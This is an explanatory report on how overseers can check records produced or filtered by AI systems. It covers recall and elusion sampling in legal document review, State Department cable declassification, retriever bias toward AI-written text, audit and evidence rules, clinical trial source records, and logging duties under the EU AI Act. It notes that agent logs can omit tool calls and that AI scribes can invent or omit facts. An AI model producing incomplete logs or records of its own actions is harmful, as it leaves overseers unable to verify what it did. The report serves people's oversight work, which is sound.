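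Lawyers have long worked on this problem. During discovery in an American civil lawsuit, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other side requests. The side that holds the documents usually decides how to search them, and its opponent sees only what it hands over.

A large company may have millions of emails, so lawyers have long used *technology-assisted review* (TAR). In its traditional form, lawyers label some documents as relevant or not, software learns from those labels to rank the rest, and people read the documents it ranks highly. With generative AI, lawyers instead write instructions describing what is relevant, and a language model labels each document.

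*Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the review found, and *precision* is the share of the selected documents that are relevant. Precision is easy to estimate because the selected documents are at hand, but recall is harder because it also depends on how many relevant documents the review discarded. The *elusion test* estimates that number by having people read a random sample of the discarded documents.

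Suppose a company has a million emails. An AI system discards 900,000, and lawyers read the other 100,000 and find 9,000 relevant ones. They then read a random 1,500 of the discarded emails and find that 3 are relevant.

1. The *elusion rate*, the share of discarded emails that are relevant, is 3/1,500, or 0.2%.
2. Applied to all 900,000, that makes about 1,800 missed emails.
3. Recall is 9,000/(9,000 + 1,800), or about 83%.

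The 83% rests on just three emails. With 95% confidence, the number of missed emails is somewhere between about 370 and 5,250, so recall could be anywhere from 63% to 96%. A larger sample narrows the range, but slowly:

| Discarded emails read | Relevant ones among them | Missed emails, 95% range | Recall, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 3 | 370 to 5,250 | 63% to 96% |
| 6,000 | 12 | 930 to 3,140 | 74% to 91% |
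| 24,000 | 48 | 1,330 to 2,390 | 79% to 87% |

These ranges allow only for chance in the sampling and assume that the lawyers judged the 100,000 emails correctly. If 2% of the 91,000 they rejected were relevant, the review missed another 1,820, and recall falls to about 71%. The elusion test cannot detect this, because those emails were never in the discarded pile. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* therefore recommends also sampling the documents that people reviewed, both accepted and rejected.

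### Do language models find more than older tools?

One recent comparison seemed to show a large advantage for language models. The law firm Redgrave tested aiR, Relativity's language model tool for document review, against Relativity's older machine-learning tool on 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. An expert read a random 1,000 of them and marked 73 as relevant. aiR had found 64 of the 73, a recall of 87.7%, and the older tool had found 47, or 64.4%. The 95% confidence intervals are 78% to 94% and 52% to 75%, respectively.

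Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and argue that these figures are not comparable. A document that the older tool selected counted as found only if junior lawyers also judged it relevant. One that aiR selected counted without anyone confirming it. Applying the same rule to both tools removes aiR's lead:

| Who makes the final decision | Recall with aiR | Recall with the older tool |
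|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software | 88% | 97.2% |

The bottom row makes the older tool look better than it is, because that tool selected 34,409 documents, or 76% of the collection. aiR's precision of 28.6% implies that it selected only about 22%. Cormack and Grossman conclude that the two tools are comparable after accounting for these trade-offs. They also found that an older method, trained on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions, roughly matched aiR. They developed that method themselves. The comparison also covers a single case on a heavily publicised subject, so its results may not apply to other cases.

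Recall also depends on who decides what is relevant. In these data, the junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert marked as relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the lawyers marked. Neither side is necessarily wrong, since relevance is often a matter of judgement. But such disagreement affects an elusion test. If a second reader found 6 relevant emails in the sample of 1,500 instead of 3, estimated recall would fall from 83% to 71%. It would be worse to have the model that discarded the emails label the sample, because it would probably repeat its mistakes.

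### What courts and opposing parties have accepted

At the Legalweek conference in March 2026, a mock judge accepted a review by aiR based on its recall and precision. In *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, Cameron (2026) objected to relying on those statistics and noted that no real court had yet issued an opinion on the question.

A federal court in California did so a few months later, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) describes LinkedIn's method. The company ran 25 keyword searches over the files of 19 employees and had aiR make the final decision on each matching document. People then checked samples of aiR's decisions in each category.

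The plaintiffs objected that the keywords removed relevant documents before aiR could review them. The elusion test would also miss any relevant email that contained none of the keywords if LinkedIn sampled only what aiR rejected. Judge Laurel Beeler replied that the plaintiffs had not shown the keywords to be too narrow, and that running aiR on everything would mean processing several terabytes. She told both sides to discuss the keywords and let the plaintiffs return to court if the two sides could not agree.

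The plaintiffs also asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, which estimate how many relevant documents its search missed. Beeler refused, because a party that wants to examine its opponent's search process must first point to a specific deficiency in it. This spares companies from speculative and expensive disputes about method. But it also makes the estimates hard to get, since the plaintiffs need evidence that documents are missing before they can see the estimate of how many. They might get that evidence from, for instance, a business partner that kept its own copies of the correspondence. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes that the order doesn't bind other courts.

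Beeler signed it on 30 June 2026. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that two days later, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of training documents that Uber's reviewers had labelled as not relevant. The sample would let the Commission judge for itself what the reviewers had taught the software to reject. That case concerned traditional TAR.

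Parties can agree to much more. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes an agreement in *James v. Cerebras* that the same district court approved on 7 July. A side that uses AI for review must disclose its instructions to the model and any filtering it did beforehand. It must also sample the documents the AI excluded, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points, which takes about 2,400 documents for a large collection. The parties expect no more than 3% of the excluded documents to be relevant (the elusion rate). If a side filters in several stages, its opponent may also sample what the filters excluded, according to ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026).

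A 3% limit on the elusion rate can be far too lenient when relevant documents are rare. In the million-email example, it would allow 27,000 missed emails among the 900,000 discarded, and recall would be 25%. A system that discarded all million emails would also pass, because only about 1.1% of them are relevant. The limit is more informative when relevant documents are common. If a review found 30,000 relevant documents and discarded 70,000 others, a 3% elusion rate would mean 2,100 missed documents and 93% recall.

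In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* in 2024, the parties disputed whether to measure recall or elusion, according to the law firm Sidley. They also disagreed about how precise the estimate should be. The plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points, which requires a sample of about 3,400 documents. OpenAI proposed 95% and 5 points, which requires about 385.

### Which diplomatic cables does the public see?

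Archives also decide which records people can see. In the United States, classified records of permanent historical value become public after 25 years unless a review exempts them. The State Department uses AI for part of that review, starting with cables, the formal reports that its embassies send home. The software is a classifier trained on human reviewers' earlier decisions. The American Historical Association explains that it sorts cables without understanding them.

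In a pilot, the State Department compared the software's decisions on more than 78,000 cables from 1997 with those of human reviewers. An official put the agreement at around 96%, according to Government Executive (2023), while FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning to revolutionize records* gives 97% to 99%.

Either figure is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all cables are harmless after 25 years. The department declassified 98% of the next batch, from 1998, so a program that declassified every cable without reading it would have agreed with 98% of those decisions.

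It is more informative to separate the two kinds of decision, as Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, did for the 1998 cables. The software gives each cable a score from 0 to 1. Below 0.1 it recommends declassifying, above 0.9 it recommends exempting, and people decide the rest. Reviewers checked some of its confident decisions, the department retrained the software, and reviewers checked again:

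| Check | Software's decision | Cables checked | Reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Declassify | 1,587 | 99.9% |
| First | Exempt | 1,427 | 86.9% |
| Second | Declassify | 2,037 | 99.5% |
| Second | Exempt | 405 | 58.1% |

In the second check, reviewers thought the software had wrongly withheld about four in ten of the cables it exempted. Stehle and colleagues attribute the low agreement to reviewers misinterpreting the guidance, and report that explaining the policy again resolved the problem. That may be right, but agreement is a weak measure here because the software learned from reviewers' decisions and reviewers then checked its work. A mistake that both made would count as a success.

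At the department, people checked every exemption before accepting it, which was a good safeguard against wrongly withholding cables. They also made the decision on every cable the software was unsure about, and checked a random sample of those it was confident could be declassified. The department accepted the software's decision on 80% of the cables without a person reading each one.

Cleared staff can inspect exempted cables again because the cables still exist, but historians have to rely on the State Department's own checks of what it withheld. The department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that AI had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024. An official said in 2026 that the department expects its work on cables to grow five-fold in the coming years, according to a Federal News Network (2026) page sponsored by a software vendor. If the share of cables exempted stays the same, checking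 all the exemptions will take five times as much work.

### Do search systems favour text written by AI?

If an archive contains both a tenant's letter and an AI summary of it, the order of the search results can determine which one an overseer uses as the record. If the summary comes first, she may check an AI-written analysis against the AI-written summary instead of the letter.

The first evidence of such a preference came from Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had language models rewrite thousands of human-written passages without changing the meaning, then ran searches over a mix of the originals and the rewrites. *Neural retrievers*, which rank texts by how closely their meaning matches the query, tended to place the AI versions higher. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) proposed that these systems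 overrate text with predictable wording, which AI text tends to have.

Newer work suggests that retrievers' preference for AI-written text comes from training. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) tested retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of queries matched with relevant passages. One retriever, Contriever, favoured human-written text on both test datasets before this training and AI-written text on both afterwards. Xion and Nejdl also found that predictable wording was a poor explanation for the preference.

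Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on labelled examples of relevance favoured AI text in nearly every case. General-purpose models varied, and while BCE favoured human text on 12 datasets, GTE favoured AI text on 13. Huang and colleagues think relevant passages in training data tend to be more fluent and specific than other passages, so retrievers learn to reward those qualities, which AI text also has. But the measured link is weak, since the correlations between predictability and ranking were only about 0.02 to 0.03 in size. An organisation can't assume its own search tool has this bias, but it can test for it by adding rewritten copies of known documents and seeing which version ranks first.

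Public AI search engines cite AI-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four of them. Of the cited pages they could read, a detection tool classed about 16% as AI-generated, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The true share may be higher, because the tool missed 31% of articles from sites known for AI-written content. These figures don't show that the engines prefer AI-written pages, because an engine that picked relevant pages at random would also cite 16% if that were the AI-written share of all relevant pages on the web.

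### Three conditions for a usable check

An overseer can measure what an AI system left out only if the discarded records survive. The organisation should keep them, or at least a random fraction, until someone has sampled them. It should also list what each filter removed, including any keyword search that ran before the AI. Without that list, the sample will cover only the records that the last filter removed.

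Someone other than the selector also has to draw the sample. If the housing association picks which discarded complaints the overseer reads, it can pick harmless ones, and if its AI system picks them, the sample may have the same gaps as the search. The overseer should draw the sample from the full list after the association has finalized it. People who don't know how the AI labelled the sampled records should then judge them.

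Neither step helps with records that the system deleted without listing them or that never reached the archive. For those, she needs an outside count of the records that should exist. The housing association's telephone company, for example, could confirm how many calls the repairs line received.

Suppose such a count shows that tenants made 1,000 complaints about damp, and the archive has 800. The overseer checks all 800 and finds that 40 repairs, or 5%, were late. The true rate is 4% (40 in 1,000) if every repair behind the 200 missing complaints was on time, and 24% (240 in 1,000) if they were all late. She can't tell from the count where in that range the true rate falls, but without the count she would have reported 5%.

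## What do auditors, courts and regulators require of records made by AI?

A count from the telephone company is useful because the housing association cannot change it. Financial auditors prefer outside records for the same reason. The company they audit writes most of the documents they read, and it may want to overstate its profits.

### How auditors rank evidence

Auditors in most countries follow the International Standards on Auditing, and the one on evidence is *ISA 500*. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the PCAOB's AS 1105. Both standards rank evidence in much the same way:

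- Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it.
- Evidence from inside the company is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly, for example by watching a stock count, is more reliable than evidence she gets second-hand.
- An original document is more reliable than a photocopy or scan.

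AI-written documents have no separate place in this ranking, so the auditor has to judge them by their source. If a company's AI system summarises a sales contract, the summary is internal evidence, and its reliability depends on the company's controls. A copy of the contract that the customer sends directly to the auditor ranks higher.

Auditors receive many outside records through the company they are auditing. The PCAOB amended AS 1105 to cover electronic information of this kind, for audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Suppose a company receives 20,000 supplier invoices by email, its AI system copies the amounts into a database, and the company gives the auditor the database. She has to find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. She can then either test whether the company changed the information, for instance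 by comparing a sample of amounts with invoices she gets from the suppliers, or test the company's controls over the process. If she tests the controls, she may never see an invoice that the company hasn't handled.

Neither set of standards expects auditors to be experts in spotting forgeries. Under the international standards, an auditor may treat a document as genuine unless she has reason to believe otherwise, in which case she must investigate. This rule worked better when forgeries tended to contain visible mistakes. A generated invoice can have the right logo, plausible prices and no spelling errors, so she may never have a reason to investigate it.

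Standard setters' guidance from 2025 deals more with fraud in general and auditors' own use of AI than with documents produced by a client's AI. The revised international standard on fraud, *ISA 240*, came out in July 2025 and applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It still requires auditors to investigate documents that may not be authentic. In June 2025 the UK audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published guidance on how audit firms should document the AI tools they use.

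### What Wirecard's auditors accepted

The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows why auditors should get confirmation directly from third parties. Wirecard reported large sums of cash in accounts that trustees supposedly held for it in Asia. In June 2020 the Financial Times reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had gone three years without asking a Singapore bank to confirm balances of up to €1 billion. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

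The trustee didn't hold the money, so only the bank could know what was in the accounts. The trustee's letters looked like outside evidence because it was a separate firm, but Wirecard had brought it in.

By the 2019 audit, €1.9 billion was supposedly in accounts at two banks in the Philippines. When EY contacted the banks, both replied that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency on 25 June 2020.

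People forged the documents without using AI. A hash or signature on the screenshots would not have exposed the forgery, because the screenshots could have been unchanged since the day someone made them. An AI system checking the same file would have found that the letters agreed with the accounts.

The PCAOB's current confirmation standard, *AS 2310*, requires an auditor to check cash held by third parties by either confirming the balance with the bank or looking it up directly in the bank's records. If she asks for confirmation, she must choose the accounts, send the requests and receive the replies herself, because the company being audited could fake the replies if it handled the letters.

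### Business records in American courts

A party who wants to use a record in an American court has to show that it is *authentic*, meaning that it is what the party claims. The party may also have to show that the rule against *hearsay* doesn't exclude the record. That rule generally excludes a statement made outside the courtroom if a party offers it to prove that what it asserts is true.

The most important exception here is Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers business records. It allows a hospital chart to prove a patient's temperature without the nurse testifying. According to *§ 33.10 Business Records*, somebody with firsthand knowledge must have supplied the information at or near the time of the event, and the organisation must make such records as a regular practice. If a witness or certificate establishes this, the court admits the record unless the opponent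 shows that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy, a burden stated in the text of the rule published by the Colorado Judicial Branch.

An AI-written medical note fits this exception awkwardly. The doctor had firsthand knowledge of the visit, but the software chose the words. If she corrected the draft from memory, the note is plausibly her record. If she signed it unread, nobody with knowledge stands behind an invented aspirin allergy. To prove that, the opponent would need the recording or the first draft, and the clinic may have deleted both. (California's law on AI police reports would at least preserve the draft.)

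A companion exception, Rule 803(7), lets a party use a missing entry as evidence that something did not happen, if the organisation regularly recorded events of that kind. The opponent can again object that the records are untrustworthy. The same reasoning would be risky for an AI agent's log. SWE-agent's logs often lacked tool calls that the model had made, so a log with no request to delete a database would be poor evidence that the model never made one.

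### Certificates for machine output and copies

*How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* (2016) explains that information a machine generates by itself is not hearsay, because the hearsay rule covers only statements by a person. A party still has to authenticate it. At Chelsea Manning's court-martial in 2013, the judge ruled that prosecutors could authenticate an archived web page by bringing a witness from the archive in San Francisco to Maryland.

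Since December 2017, two rules have let a written certificate replace such a witness:

- *Rule 902(13)* covers records from an electronic process "that produces an accurate result". For example, Windows automatically records which USB drives somebody plugs into a computer. A forensic technician can certify that this process is accurate and that a printout matches what the computer stored.
- *Rule 902(14)* covers copies of data. A technician who copies a phone can compare the hash of the copy with the hash of the original and certify that they match.

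Under either rule, the party must give the other side notice and let it inspect the certificate. If the other side doesn't dispute the process in time, the technician doesn't have to appear in court.

Certification under Rule 902(14) shows that a copy matches the original, so a false note copied correctly would pass. Rule 902(13) goes further by requiring certification that the process that generated the record produces accurate results. But the party offering the record obtains the certification, and the rule sets no maximum error rate. It is hard to say what an AI scribe vendor could honestly certify when the measured share of notes with an error can be 28% or 97%, depending on how reviewers count errors.

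A certificate also does not show that a record's content is true. In *United States v. Browne*, prosecutors offered Facebook chats as Facebook's business records. A federal appeals court accepted them as such only to show that certain accounts had exchanged messages at certain times. Facebook did not verify or rely on what people wrote, so the content needed other support. By the same reasoning, a certificate for an AI agent's log would not show that the agent's messages were true.

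### Proposed Rule 707

A human expert's opinion has to satisfy Rule 702, which requires that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably. The standard is less clear when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by somebody who merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the evidence rules.

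The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. Under its May 2026 revision, a party offering such a conclusion would have to show that it helps the judge or jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that the methods are reliable, and that the system applied them reliably to the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to show this, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as tests showing a low error rate. The party would also have to notify its opponent in advance.

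The draft note that accompanies the rule suggests that judges consider whether anybody has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether the opponent knows enough about how it works. It also suggests that they consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the result. Having deleted a recording could therefore hurt a party's case. But all of these questions concern the system, so an AI scribe that did well in independent tests could satisfy them even if its own note is the only record of what a particular patient said.

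Rule 707 would probably not cover most AI-written notes, because it applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee's example was an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis. A note that the patient complained of chest pain would probably not be covered, because an ordinary witness could have heard the complaint. If the AI scribe adds a likely diagnosis, that part might be covered.

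Furman reports that supporters of the proposed rule, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage more of this evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

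The American Association for Justice, an association of lawyers, argued that the version of Rule 707 published for comment was too broad and could cover location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit, according to the National Law Review. Others thought it too narrow, because it applies only when a party acknowledges that AI produced the evidence. Experts on complex systems are expensive, which would favour the richer side. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) supported the aim but predicted that the wording would let in more unreliable testimony. Lawyers for Civil Justice, in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, raised the concern that a conclusion that passes the test might still reach the jury with nobody to question about it. The draft note acknowledges this problem and proposes that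 judges consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

The objection about scope has been the hardest to answer. In May the committee replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which it defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A spreadsheet that recommends when to reorder stock arguably meets that definition. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that expert panellists at a meeting on 15 October 2026 again struggled to separate AI output from that of ordinary software.

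Rule 707 is still a draft. The committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to move it forward, and any revised version would need a new round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that no version could take effect for more than three years. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

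The committee has also drafted, but not proposed, a rule on deepfakes. A party who alleges that AI fabricated an item would first have to produce some evidence of this. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. Baker Botts reports that only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced a deepfake challenge, and Furman cites the lack of cases as a reason to wait. The draft would be of little use against a scribe's mistake, because a note that the clinic's software wrote and the doctor signed is authentic even when it is wrong.

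### Clinical trials and the source record

Drug companies have used a form of spot-check in clinical trials for decades. Hospital staff write down what happens to each participant and then copy the relevant facts into the trial's database. In *source data verification*, a monitor working for the company that runs the trial (the *sponsor*) compares the database with the hospital's records. The database is the analysis being checked, and the patient's chart is the primary record.

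Suppose a participant mentions that she had severe headaches for three days after taking the drug, and the AI scribe leaves this out of the note. The trial coordinator reads the note and enters no side effects. The monitor compares the entry with the note and finds that they match, so the trial's results make the drug look safer than it is.

*ICH E6(R3)* is the international standard for running clinical trials. Regulators and the drug industry agreed on it in January 2025, and it has applied in the European Union since July of that year. It has no special rule for AI-drafted notes. It defines source records as original documents or data, or certified copies. These records should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original, accurate and complete. Changes must be traceable and must not hide the original entry.

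When a scribe is involved, these requirements don't settle whether the original is the recording, the transcript, the first draft or the signed note. Under ICH E6(R3), the investigator, who is the doctor in charge at the hospital, defines the source records before the trial starts. If she names the signed note, the monitor will use that, and there may be no record of what the doctor changed before signing. If she names the recording, the monitor can check whether the participant mentioned headaches, but the hospital must keep the recordings as long as its other trial records.

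ICH E6(R3) also states that the sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data that hospitals enter. The sponsor has a financial interest in the result, and with exclusive control it could alter the data undetected. This rule protects the data after entry, as an anchor protects a log, but it does not help if the scribe never wrote down a headache.

Regulators have published more on AI in clinical trials generally. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The agency asks companies to specify what the AI will do and to test it more thoroughly when its output has more influence and a wrong decision would do more harm. The guidance could cover an AI scribe at a trial hospital if the scribe's notes supply the safety data. But the hospital may have bought the scribe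 for all its patients, and the drug company may not know it is in use.

### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for *high-risk* systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and asylum decisions, and AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may fall outside both groups.

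Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. For systems that recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

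Article 19 requires the *provider*, the company that supplies the system, to keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law requires otherwise. Organisations that use the system have a similar duty under Article 26. Six months may be too short for a dispute. If a recruitment system rejects an applicant in January and she learns in September that it misread her qualifications, the log may already have been deleted.

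A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, as Zhao notes. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

Neither Article 12 nor Article 19 requires the provider to have anything but its own software write the log, or to lodge a hash with an outsider. A provider could therefore comply with a log that only its own system writes, and Zhao proves that such a log cannot by itself support a claim that every action followed a policy. Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Zhao found that the technical standards being drafted in September 2026 didn't specify this either, at least in the drafts available.

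The most detailed draft on agents comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. It covers how AI agents obtain permission to act. Under the draft, audit records must be tamper-evident, and a user's click in the agent's own window does not count as authorisation by itself. But Zhao points out that the minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not its details. A log could comply by recording that the agent asked to send an email and omitting the address. In its guidance on agents, OWASP, a software security non-profit, asks developers to log such details.

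Another draft, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers the documentation of datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. It would help an auditor establish which model a company used, but not what an agent did with it. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a project on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. None of these documents creates a legal duty by itself, although a regulator or a customer's contract could require a company to follow one.

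### Unaltered, reliable or independent?

The rules differ in which property of a record they ask for:

| Rule | An unaltered record? | A reliable process? | An independent source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISA 500 and AS 1105 | Yes, by testing the information or the controls | Yes, for internal information | Preferred; US auditors must go to the bank for cash |
| Rule 803(6), business records | Not directly | Regular practice, unless the opponent shows a reason for distrust | No, but a person must have had firsthand knowledge |
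| Rule 902(13), machine output | Not directly | Yes, on a certificate | No |
| Rule 902(14), copies | Yes, usually by comparing hashes | Only for the copying | No |
| Draft Rule 707 | Not directly | Yes, usually through an expert | No, though independent tests of the system count |
| ICH E6(R3), clinical trials | Yes, through traceable changes | Yes, through validated systems | No, but the sponsor may not control the data alone |
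| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Not explicitly | The system must be able to log | No |
| IETF draft on agents | Yes | Partly, through minimum fields | No |

The invented aspirin allergy could go undetected under most of these rules. A technician could certify that a copy of the note was exact, and a trial monitor would find that the database matched the note. A court would probably admit the note as a business record unless the patient's lawyer could show that it was untrustworthy. Draft Rule 707 might reveal the scribe's general error rate, but not the error in this note.

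An auditor who treated the allergy like Wirecard's cash would ask someone who knew whether the patient had it and had not read the note. The patient could say that she takes aspirin, and a pharmacy's records might show that she has bought it for years. Auditors can check cash this way because a company has few bank accounts and each may hold a large sum. A hospital with a million notes would have to choose which facts to confirm by telephone, and allergies would be a sensible place to start.
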